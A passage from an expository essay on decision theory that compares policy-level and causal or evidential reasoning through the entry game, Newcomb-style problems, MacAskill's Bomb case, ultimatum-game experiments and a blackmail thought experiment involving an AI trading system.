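*q* > (*D* − *F*) / [(*D* − *F*) + (*D* − *A*)].

With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, this threshold is 2/3. If a price war gave the incumbent −50 instead of 0, the threshold would be 52/53, or about 98 per cent. A policy-level incumbent weighs the gain from deterrence against how often it would have to fight, so it doesn't make every threat that would be useful if it worked.

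In the other cases, the prize is so much larger than the cost that a predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance:

| Case | Accuracy above which the costly policy is better |
|---|---|
| **Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes** | about 50.03% |
| **Newcomb's problem with an opaque box** | 50.05% |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | 50.5% |
| **Entry game** | about 66.7% |

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested a learning agent on a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. The predictor, whose accuracy is α, reads this policy and fills the opaque box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The agent's expected winnings are therefore

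10[*p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − *p*).

This sum rises with *p* if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below 0.55, so the best policy is to always take one box in the first case and always take both in the second. The agent consistently chose the best policy when given full information about the payoffs. The experiment shows that a program can follow the policy rule when the environment responds to its policy, but it doesn't test whether other players would respond in this way.

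Whether an entrant should follow a forecast depends on the share *f* of incumbents that are fighters. With its original payoffs, the entrant should stay out only if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. By Bayes' rule, it should stay out after a forecast of a fight if *f* is above 1 − *q*, and enter after a forecast of accommodation if *f* is below *q*. If *q* is 0.8, it should therefore act on its forecasts only if between 20 and 80 per cent of incumbents are fighters.

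If nearly all incumbents are fighters, a sensible entrant stays out even when it forecasts accommodation, because the forecast is probably wrong. An incumbent that would accommodate then also gets 2, so being a fighter has no advantage. The threshold of 2/3 applies only when entrants act on their forecasts about the particular incumbent.

### When the theories agree with backward induction

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, evidential, causal and functional decision theory all recommend the same act if, apart from its correlation with the agent's own decision procedure, the act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. This holds when nobody predicts or copies the agent, and the other players respond only to the moves they see. For example, a chess player can respond to a move on the board without knowing what the opponent would have done in some other position.

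Even then, the policy rule matches backward induction only at nodes that play might reach. Like Nash equilibrium, it allows the incumbent to plan to fight if the entrant is certain to stay out. The policy rule and backward induction agree at every node if every move has a small probability of happening by mistake, and neither these mistakes nor the other players' intentions depend on the agent's policy. The incumbent then plans to accommodate, as it does under Selten's trembles.

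The agent must also remember its earlier moves and observations. Otherwise, a single decision may apply at several nodes, as it does for the absent-minded driver, and choosing the best act at each node may not produce the best policy.

The recommendations can agree even when someone does predict the agent. If the entrant's forecasts are right less than two thirds of the time, the incumbent does better with a policy of accommodating, which backward induction also recommends. They also agree when backward induction already produces the agent's best possible result. In Halpern's game, where Ann and Bob always receive the same payoff, both continue throughout and get 3 each. Ann couldn't do better even if Bob could read her policy perfectly, so she has no reason to plan anything she wouldn't want to carry out.

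## Whether it is rational to follow the policy once its cost has arrived

Policy-level theorists think that an incumbent with a policy of fighting should fight even when an entrant has come in regardless and accommodating would now pay more. Their argument against subgame perfection has four steps:

1. We should judge a theory of rational choice by how well its followers do.
2. People who follow the best policy do better than people who pick the best act at each node.
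3. The comparison is fair, since both groups face the same problems and are free to act in the same ways.
4. An act that the best policy prescribes is therefore rational, even if another act would now give the agent a higher payoff.

### Counting the winnings

Whether fighters do better depends on which incumbents we compare. The table gives average payoffs when entrants act on forecasts that are right 90 per cent of the time.

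| | Fighters | Accommodators |
|---|---|---|
| **All incumbents** | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| **Those whose entrant stayed out** | 2 | 2 |
| **Those whose entrant came in** | 0 | 1 |

Accommodators do at least as well as fighters whatever the entrant did. They fall behind overall because nine in ten accommodators face an entrant, compared with one in ten fighters. Schwarz describes the same ambiguity about who does better in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Among people who face the same choice of this kind, those who follow causal decision theory do better. Those who follow functional decision theory may still do better over a lifetime, because they get better choices. Schwarz thinks an engineer designing an agent should count that advantage, but he doesn't think it shows which act is rational.

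One-boxers make the point with a taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million. The box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If a good predictor rewards irrational people, they will get rich, and their money is no evidence that they chose well.

Lewis wanted one-boxers to accept at least that a predictor could reward irrationality, but he found that they don't have to. Suppose a predictor promises a million for whichever choice evidential decision theory calls irrational. If that choice were taking both boxes, then taking both would be strong evidence of a million, so evidential theory would call it rational after all. The same is true of taking one box, so the promise contradicts itself. A policy-level theorist can say something similar,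 since rewarding a policy richly enough makes it the best policy. Lewis concluded that the two sides were at a standoff, and Bales (2018) also argues in *Richness and rationality* that the taunt doesn't settle the matter.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a comparison that a two-boxer could accept. With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. But one-boxers find the opaque box full 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for two-boxers. If the two groups had equal opportunities, finding the box full equally often, two-boxers would always average $1,000 more. They would average $901,000 against $900,000 if the rate were 90 per cent for both groups, and $101,000 against $100,000 if it were 10 per cent. Gallow's two-boxer concludes that the mark of rationality is creating wealth rather than ending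 up with it.

Equal opportunities are hard to define in general. In another of Gallow's games, a predictor with 80 per cent accuracy puts $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the player not to choose. People who choose the black door average $20, but with the money in the same places they would have averaged $80 by choosing the white one. The same is true in reverse for people who choose the white door, so neither choice is rational on the simplest version of this standard, and Gallow's two-boxer has to revise the standard.

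Policy-level theorists object, more basically, that the purpose of being a fighter is to keep entrants out, so comparing fighters and accommodators as though both faced entry equally often removes the effect we were trying to measure. A causal theorist will answer that an incumbent already facing an entrant can no longer deter it.

The argument from riches is awkward for evidential theorists. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that their success in Newcomb's problem doesn't generalise. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which they do badly. A player sees a coin toss and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted the player's plan hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. After heads, "Up" is always better for the player. If the player would also announce "Up" after tails, the demon learns nothing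 from the announcement and guesses at random, and the player's four payoffs are 40, 400, 40 and 28, which average 127. If the player would announce "Down" after tails, the demon always guesses correctly, and the player gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

An evidential theorist who sees tails expects 44 from "Down" and 34 from "Up", so she announces "Down" and averages 42. Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends "Up", which averages 127. Weatherson doesn't count this in Gallow's favor, because the result depends on the prize of 400. If the prize were below 60, the evidential theorist would average more, yet neither theory's recommendation after tails depends on the prize, when the player can no longer win it.

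Weatherson leaves open whether a theory such as functional decision theory can appeal to riches. The policy rule's recommendation depends on the size of the prize. Someone who follows the rule compares 127 with 42 and plans to announce "Up" both times, but would switch to "Down" after tails if the prize fell below 60. Policy-level theorists can therefore use the argument from riches more consistently than evidential theorists.

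### Judging acts and judging procedures

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, questions whether we should judge a theory by its followers' success at all. He distinguishes a standard for right action from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb about when to bring out the queen. Causal decision theory is a standard for acts. If people who consciously apply it do badly, that may be a reason to use another procedure, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

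Yudkowsky and Soares find this separation strange. They argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, and that it would be odd to have to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her. MacAskill replies that it depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, he would want her to follow something else. He adds that the best procedure for a human would be a collection of rough heuristics, since nobody could do the calculations that any of these theories require.

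Abram Demski, a defender of updateless decision theory, wrote in comments on MacAskill's essay that the theory does best in the sense that its policies have the highest expected payoff under the initial probabilities that define a problem. This standard answers the charge of vagueness but also makes the second step of the argument true almost by definition. Causal theorists can agree that the best policy has the highest initial expected payoff but deny that an agent who has since learned more should still follow that policy.

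### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every problem. A predictor could reward people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to choose in general. They claim success only in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in that problem, not on how it reaches its decision. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason.

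Schwarz objects that this assumes what is in dispute. A causal theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't influence when she chooses. The problem is fair only if the forecast depends on her choice in the relevant sense, and causal theorists deny that it does.

The definition is also unclear in itself. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a functional agent. The punishment depends only on what players do, but the functional agent always loses. They regard this game as unfair to her and admit that they have no general way to rule out such cases.

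In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz adds a reversed version called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon fills the opaque one only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, which gives $1,000 to people who would take one box in the original problem and $1,001,000 to people who would take both.

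The Revenge is unfair by the definition of fairness because its reward depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the two problems, since both demons reward a disposition. The one difference is that people in the original problem can earn the million by how they act in that problem, but this doesn't help someone choosing a policy for life. If an agent will face one of the two problems and the predictions are perfect, being a one-boxer is the better policy only if the original is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge.

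A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. That is plausible, but it shifts the defense of one-boxing from the fairness of the problem to how common such situations are. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and one another, so many everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem may have different payoffs.

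### The Bomb case

Even if followers of the best policy do better in a fair comparison, it may not follow that each act the policy prescribes is rational. MacAskill tests this inference with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note telling you so. If she had predicted that you would take Left, she would not have put a bomb in it. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

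You can see the bomb, so an evidential or causal theorist pays the $100. A functional theorist compares policies for someone who sees the bomb and the note:

- **Take Right.** The predictor almost certainly foresees this and plants the bomb, so the policy costs about $100.
- **Take Left.** The predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the policy costs nothing, apart from a chance of 1 in 10²⁴ of burning to death.

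Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as losing $100. People run much larger risks of dying when they drive to a cheaper shop. Under the policy rule, you should therefore take Left, even though you can see that it will kill you.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of the situation and of the outcome of each option should choose the option with the highest payoff. Subgame perfection requires the same of the last player to move when no chance events remain.

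Defenders reply that the case singles out the one time in a trillion trillion that the policy fails. In the comments, Demski compares the objection to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then calls the bet irrational, and another commenter compares it to calling passengers fools for boarding a plane that crashed. But you still have a decision to make, unlike the gambler and the passengers. If a passenger on the falling plane found a parachute, nobody would tell him that he shouldn't use it because boarding had been a good bet.

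The horror of the case may also distort people's judgment. One commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Taking Left is then the better policy as long as the predictor errs in fewer than one case in eleven. Following that policy after an error seems less outrageous than it did with the bomb, but the objection still applies, because you would be choosing to lose $1,000 when you could lose $100.

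Some defenders point out that the predictor worked by simulating you. If the simulation also saw a bomb, you might be the simulation, and choosing Left would then save the real person $100. A commenter sympathetic to updateless theory found two limits to this reply. If the simulation saw an empty box, what you do on seeing a bomb doesn't affect the prediction, and the policy rule also tells you to take Right. And if you care only about yourself, you should take Right even if the simulation saw a bomb, because if you are the simulation you will vanish whatever you choose, and if you are real Left will burn you. The commenter conceded that updateless theory can't represent such selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

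A better reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should keep his $1,000 once he is safely in the city, though many people think he should pay. MacAskill accepts that paying is the wrong act, but people who reject both verdicts need a principle that distinguishes the cases.

Gauthier's 1994 test offers a possible compromise, if we apply it to dispositions as well as to explicit commitments. Under this test, an agent should act on a disposition only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never had it. The hitchhiker should pay, because without the disposition to pay he would probably have died in the desert. The person facing the bomb should take Right, because taking the bomb is far worse than the $100 she would have lost if she had never been disposed to take Left. A policy-level theorist can't adopt this compromise without giving up the best policy,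 because predictors will expect an agent known to abandon failed policies to do so.

### What depends on the agent's decision

MacAskill also doubts that functional decision theory captures what attracts people to one-boxing. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so an agent following the theory treats the correlation as merely statistical and takes both boxes. Several commenters accepted this result. Her prediction depends only on nationality, so the opaque box stays empty even if an English person takes one box.

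That answer makes the right choice depend on whether something counts as a prediction. Suppose a brain condition makes people take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, puts a million dollars in it. A functional agent takes both boxes. If instead a person inspects the agent's brain and puts in the money on finding the condition, the functional agent presumably takes only one. MacAskill describes a series of cases in between, with increasingly sophisticated inspectors, and finds it implausible that a tiny change from one case to the next should reverse the right choice.

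Commenters replied that choices often switch suddenly, as when a small change in price makes one hotel cheaper than another. But at that point the hotels are almost equally good, whereas MacAskill's two options may differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars just before and just after the switch. The reply works only if the forecast can depend on the agent's decision in degrees, and functional decision theory doesn't yet have a way to measure those degrees.

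MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. It performs the same calculation as ours in different notation if the sign means "positive" there, but a different calculation if the sign means "negative". A commenter answered that only a correspondence relevant to the problem matters, such as the one between "two-box" and its French translation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right if the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. This is a fair defence of the theory's answer if we grant the dependence, but it leaves open MacAskill's question of when we should grant it.

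Schwarz worries that an agent who follows functional decision theory takes responsibility for too much. In his example, a man who follows the theory is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. Suppose he values a happy life at 10, a miserable one at 4 and never existing at 0, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his father decided by the same procedure. If the procedure's output were "no children", his father would probably have had none, so the son would exist with a probability of only 0.2, and the expected value would be 2. If the output were "have children", the value would be 4. He therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his position has none and gets 10.

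Commenters objected that the story is incoherent if every generation reasons this way, because some ancestor must have had children for another reason. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to think that his father faced the same choice, not certainty. Evaluating the output of a shared procedure, instead of one's own policy, has the unusual result that the man imagines his father choosing differently. Schwarz asks why the man shouldn't simply suppose that *he* is the kind of person who chooses a given act. He would then no longer imagine his father choosing differently, but he might also lose his reason to cooperate with an exact copy of himself.

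Schwarz finds some of functional decision theory's recommendations insane, including refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, but he admits he can't prove this from neutral premises. To get the benefits of a firm disposition, he would instead build an agent that follows causal decision theory but has pride and cares about others. This is good engineering advice, but like MacIntosh's proposal, it changes the payoffs and doesn't settle what an agent should do under the original ones.

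### Whether the theory endorses itself

Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer their theory because they think a correct theory of rational choice should approve of its own use. Causal decision theory fails this requirement, since it advises people who expect to meet predictors to become one-boxers beforehand.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) argues that functional decision theory fails the same requirement. In its example, someone copies an agent and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in randomly assigned roles as guard and inmate. Each learns its role but can't communicate with the other. The inmate's payoff comes first.

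| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

In the main version of functional decision theory, the guard asks what would follow if the procedure gave a different output for *the guard's* observation. The inmate has a different observation, and a procedure can give different outputs for different observations, so the guard treats the inmate's choice as fixed. Defecting is then better by 2 if the inmate cooperates and by 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and both defect. Before learning its role, an agent can expect −0.5, the average of −1 and 0. It could expect 3.5 if both copies followed a policy of cooperating in either role, so an agent that knew the game was coming would want to replace its theory.

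A reader pointed out that the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which chooses whole policies, avoids the problem. That version compares all four combinations of moves for guard and inmate and picks cooperation in both roles. The writer agreed, so the objection succeeds only against the version that chooses one act at a time.

An agent that follows the policy version would not want to change its decision theory, but this supports the theory less than it seems to. The agent always ranks policies by its initial probabilities, so it has no reason to want a successor that uses the same ranking but acts differently. It is stable because it refuses to re-rank policies after an observation, which is the feature that critics reject. Causal theorists can also explain why they would want to change themselves. Predictors reward people for being a certain way, just as the public rewards a government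 for appointing a strict central banker.

### Theories of commitment

As a compromise, MacAskill proposes using causal decision theory to assess dispositions, rules and kinds of person as well as acts, and accepting that the verdicts can differ. On his view, paying the driver is irrational, but it may come from a disposition that was rational to have. Lewis similarly said that it can be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to actually retaliate. On this reading, people would use policy-level theories to decide what to commit themselves to and causal decision theory to judge which act is rational.

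The compromise explains why both sides find their own view obvious. They agree that the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, if he can do so before the driver arrives, and that an incumbent should become one that fights, if entrants can tell. They also agree on what paying and fighting will cost when the time comes. If "rational" could apply to either the policy or the act, some of the dispute would be about what the word means.

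But some disagreements would remain, including one about people who had no chance to commit themselves, such as someone who first hears of Omega's offer after the coin has landed tails. An updateless theorist tells her to pay, but if dispositions are assessed by their causal effects, she has no reason to, since she gains nothing by becoming a person who pays.

Schwarz and policy-level theorists also disagree about whether an agent that has committed itself still has a choice. Schwarz is sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents would be able to bind themselves, but he thinks a bound agent no longer decides anything when the time comes and just carries out its plan like a machine. Subgame perfection allows a price war by an incumbent that is bound in this way, and the compromise counts a price war by an unbound incumbent as irrational. Policy-level theorists think an agent can be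 free to accommodate, see that accommodating pays more, and still have good reason to fight.

The two sides would also give different advice to an entrant who knows only that the incumbent is rational. If rational incumbents choose the best act, the entrant should enter. If they follow the best policy and can foresee that entrants will reason about their policy, the entrant may do better to stay out.

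## Ultimatums and blackmail

In the entry game, only the incumbent chose a policy, and the entrant made its best reply to it. Bargaining is harder to analyse because each side can have a policy about what to demand and what to refuse.

The simplest example is the ultimatum game. Two strangers have $10 to divide and play only once. One of them, the proposer, offers a share to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she rejects, both get nothing.

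*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats the game as a model of any bargain without a market price. Suppose the only used car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer, so a trade would create a gain of $3,000. A buyer who convincingly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of that gain, much like a proposer who offers $1 out of $10.

### Who gets the nine dollars

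Suppose offers must be in whole dollars from $1 to $9, and both players care only about their own money. Backward induction takes two steps:

1. A responder with an offer of $1 compares 1 with 0 and accepts. She accepts every larger offer for the same reason.
2. The proposer expects her to accept anything, so he offers $1 and keeps $9.

This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, but Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any split can be a Nash equilibrium. If the responder would reject everything below $6, the proposer's best reply is to offer $6, and the responder never has to carry out her threat.

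Suppose the responder chooses by policy, while the proposer reasons step by step and can predict her answer to every offer. If her policy is to reject anything below *d* dollars, he gets 10 − *d* by offering *d* and nothing by offering less. He offers *d* even when *d* is 9, because $1 is better than nothing, so her best policy is to demand $9. If instead the proposer chooses by policy and the responder reasons step by step, he offers $1 and keeps $9.

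When both players choose by policy, neither split is an obvious result. Each looks for a policy that will make the other give in. If she insists on $9 and he insists on offering $1, both get nothing. Each would gain by binding themselves first, but neither has an obvious way to do so. Yudkowsky reports that nobody has derived a solution from a formal decision theory.

*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, an online essay, suggests that an agent should choose one policy for both roles and expect to meet someone with a similar policy. It concludes that the agent should offer $5 as proposer and demand $5 as responder. This would do better than demanding nearly everything in both roles. But two agents who offer $2 and accept $2 would also average $5, since each would get $8 half the time and $2 the other half. The argument shows that the two policies have to be compatible, but it doesn't single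 out the equal split. The best reason to choose $5 may be that it is a Schelling point, a solution that stands out enough for people to settle on it without talking to each other.

### Rejecting low offers some of the time

Yudkowsky's own proposal, which he calls informal, starts from what the responder considers a fair share. He suggests the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount they add across all the orders in which the players could join. In this game, whoever joins second adds the whole $10, so each player adds $5 on average.

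A responder who accepts every offer below $5 will attract low offers. But if she rejects all of them, a proposer who sincerely believes that $4.99 is fair will leave them both with nothing. Yudkowsky's responder therefore accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer *q* with probability

*p* = [5 / (10 − *q*)]¹·⁰¹.

If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would keep 10 − *q* with probability 5/(10 − *q*), for an average of $5 whatever he offered. With an exponent of 1.01, his average is slightly below $5 and drops a little further as he offers less.

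For an offer of $4, the fraction is 5/6, and *p* is about 0.832. The proposer averages 6 × 0.832, or $4.99, and the responder averages 4 × 0.832, or $3.33. The proposer would have averaged a cent more by offering $5.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| **$4** | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
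| **$3** | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| **$1** | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

The last column shows what this policy costs. Even if the proposer honestly thinks $4 is fair, the players lose the deal about one time in six. The responder has to go through with those rejections, although each one costs her $4. Subgame perfection rules out even a small chance of rejecting the offer. The expected loss is much smaller when the players nearly agree, since she would accept an offer of $4.99 about 99.8 per cent of the time.

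Yudkowsky devised the rule after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can both avoid all waste and give the players no reason to lie about what they want. The rule allows some waste in order to remove the reward for low offers. A proposer can use the same idea against a responder who accepts nothing below $9. If he offers $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, she rejects the $1 offers and averages $4.50, which is less than she would get by accepting $5.

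The rule doesn't determine which share is fair. A responder who thinks she deserves $9 could replace the 5 in the formula with a 1, and a proposer who knew this would do best by offering $9. A commenter on the online essay makes the general point that responders can choose acceptance probabilities that favour almost any split. But if the proposer offers $5 anyway, this responder accepts only about 20 per cent of the time, and each of them averages about $1. The rule therefore discourages departures from a shared idea of fairness only if the players already have one.

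### How people divide the money

The economist Werner Güth knew from earlier experiments that people with full control over a reward often shared it fairly. He wanted to test whether they would still do so in the simplest strategic setting, and he got 1,000 German marks to pay for the experiment. The results appeared in Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*.

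According to Falk's lecture slides *Bargaining experiments*, 21 pairs divided sums of between 4 and 10 marks. All the proposers offered more than 1 mark. The average offer was 37 per cent, and seven proposers offered half. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. The responders rejected five of these 21 offers. Experience moved the proposers towards the subgame-perfect split, but some responders still preferred nothing to a small share.

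Later experiments found the same pattern. Of the 875 offers Falk pools from studies in several countries, 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money and fewer than 4 per cent were below a fifth. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) reports that responders reject offers below a fifth about 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Larger sums don't seem to make much difference. In a 1995 experiment in Indonesia, Lisa Cameron had people divide as much as three months' income, and responders were about as willing to reject an offer as when the stakes were small.

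Yudkowsky lists acceptance rates from one experiment, which we can compare with his rule.

| Offer | People who accepted | Proposer's average against people | Proposer's average under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 96% | $4.80 | $5.00 |
| **$4** | 79% | $4.74 | $4.99 |
| **$3** | 45% | $3.15 | $4.98 |
| **$2** | 27% | $2.16 | $4.98 |
| **$1** | 20% | $1.80 | $4.97 |

People punish low offers far more severely than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests that this could make sense if some responders are "doves" who accept almost anything. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while doves accept it with probability 0.9, which gives the proposer $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. The other responders would then have to reject $3 more often to deter proposers from offering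 it.

Proposers seem to anticipate that responders will reject low offers. *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Zamir, 2000) describes an experiment in which people in the United States, Yugoslavia, Israel and Japan played ten rounds with 1,000 points to divide. American responders accepted only four of the 15 offers of 300, so those offers earned proposers an average of 187 points. By the last round, the most common offer was 500 in the United States and Yugoslavia and 400 in Israel. In each of these three countries, the most common offer also earned proposers the most. In Japan, 400 and 450 were equally common, and 450 earned the most.

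In another experiment, Eyal Winter and Zamir secretly mixed computer programs in with the players, who had 100 points to divide. When the programs made and accepted low offers, the most common human offer fell to 30 points, and in one session with tougher programs it fell to 20. The proposers behaved much like the entrant in the entry game, who stays out only when a fight is likely. The responders' behaviour, rather than the proposers', is hard to reconcile with subgame perfection.

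### What the proposer could have done instead

Responders also care about which other offers the proposer could have made. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers only two options. One was always to keep 8 points and offer 2. The other varied across three versions of the game: an equal split, 2 points for the proposer and 8 for the responder, or all 10 for the proposer. How often responders rejected the offer of 2 points depended on the alternative, and they rejected it less often when the proposer could not have made a more generous offer.

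This means that a responder's payoff can't depend only on how much each player receives. It is less clear how to describe what else matters. In *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, Hinz and Nicklisch (2015) tested two theories of kindness on nearly 500 people in 12 small ultimatum games. A theory that compares an offer with each alternative in turn predicted rejections well when the proposer had two options, but poorly when the proposer had four. A theory that measures how far an offer falls from the midpoint of the possible offers also did poorly.

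Responses also vary by culture. Falk's slides include results that Joseph Henrich and his colleagues collected in small-scale societies, where the average offer ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent in Lamelara, Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one of 21 offers, while the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, whose average offer was 38 per cent, rejected ten of 25. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* adds that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of *more* than half. Those responders can't have been holding out for a bigger share. CORE Econ suggests that they may have refused because a large gift would have left them with a debt that was hard to repay.

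### Why people turn down money

One explanation is that responders care about fairness. If a responder feels worse accepting $2 from someone who keeps $8 than getting nothing, rejecting the offer gives her the highest payoff, so it is subgame-perfect. *Does Economic Theory Fail?*, a chapter from a book on behavioural economics, concludes that the experiments refute the assumption that people are selfish rather than the assumption that they choose rationally.

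Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment that tests what this concern for fairness consists of. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep 8 and offer 2. When a rejection left both players with nothing, responders rejected the unequal offer 56 per cent of the time. In another version, a rejection took 2 from each player, leaving the proposer with 6 and the responder with nothing. Rejecting could no longer narrow the gap, but 19 per cent of responders still rejected the offer. So some people want to reduce inequality, and some want to punish a greedy proposer even when that leaves the inequality unchanged.

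Zamir prefers to explain part of the behaviour by habit. Outside a laboratory, people rarely bargain anonymously and only once, and anyone who accepts every offer will soon get bad ones. People may therefore learn a rule of rejecting low offers and follow it even where it does them no good. Aumann calls this "rule rationality", as opposed to "act rationality".

Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir tested whether responders reject offers in order to influence later proposers. Each proposer met each responder only once over eight rounds, so nobody could build a personal reputation. In some sessions, proposers learned each response at once, and in others only at the end. Responders rejected 40.6 per cent of unequal offers in the first case and 22.5 per cent in the second. The difference disappeared in the last two rounds, when there was little left to gain by influencing proposers. This supports the view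 that responders were partly protecting their group's reputation. But rejections that proposers didn't see until the end can't have served that purpose, so anger or habit must account for them.

The third explanation is that people reject low offers because doing so is part of a good policy. Yudkowsky thinks people behave much like agents who know one another's policies. This would explain why they are more willing to accept $2 when the proposer couldn't have offered more, since a policy of rejecting that offer wouldn't get them a better one. However, a responder who wants to punish greed would also be more willing to accept $2 in that case.

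The policy explanation is also weaker when the players are strangers. An anonymous proposer can't read a particular responder's policy, so he can only consider what responders usually do, and one person's policy has almost no effect on that. Under the policy rule, a selfish responder should therefore accept $1, unless she thinks many other people's decisions depend on the same reasoning as hers. A reader of the online essay imagined playing once over Twitter, under nicknames that change after every game, and asked whether anyone should still reject an offer of one cent. Another reader answered that if people accepted such offers, they would be offered a cent every time. That is true, but each responder benefits from other people's rejections whether or not she rejects offers too.

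Yudkowsky concedes that human subjects don't know one another's decision procedures and perhaps shouldn't act as if they did. The experiments show that responders as a group earn more because many of them refuse low offers, but not that refusing is rational for someone who cares only about money. The evidence on hidden rejections suggests that many responders care about something other than money.

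### Paying 100 million or losing 150 million

A responder who rejects an offer gives up a gain, but an agent that refuses blackmail can suffer a much larger loss. Soares and Fallenstein give an example they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI system has become rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty obtains its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is very cautious, so he will release it only if he is quite sure the AI will pay.

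Once the researcher has released the virus, the agent loses 100 million if it pays and 150 million if it refuses. An agent that uses backward induction therefore pays, and the researcher releases the virus because he can predict this. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher predicts the refusal and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

Like the incumbent's threat to fight, the agent's refusal is part of a Nash equilibrium but not of a subgame-perfect one. A causal decision theorist would build the agent to refuse, but would tell it to pay once the virus had been released.

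Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant, Retro Blackmail, in which a causal reasoner turns down a commitment device that would seem to solve its problem. The researcher copies the agent's original code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. He knows about this opportunity and hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. The agent reasons that he will base his prediction on the copied code, which it can no longer change. If the virus is coming anyway, being unable to pay would cost it another $50 million. An agent that was sure the researcher expected it to pay would even give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A policy-level agent instead reasons that the copy will make the same choice about rewriting itself as it does, so it accepts the rewrite and the researcher doesn't blackmail it.

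### When refusing pays

Refusing helps only if the blackmailer's decision to attack depends on whether the agent would refuse. Suppose a share *s* of the blackmailers who would attack a known payer would leave a known refuser alone. Per potential attack, paying costs 100 million and refusing costs an average of 150(1 − *s*) million, so refusing is cheaper when *s* is above one third. In the original case, *s* is 1 because the researcher never attacks a refuser.

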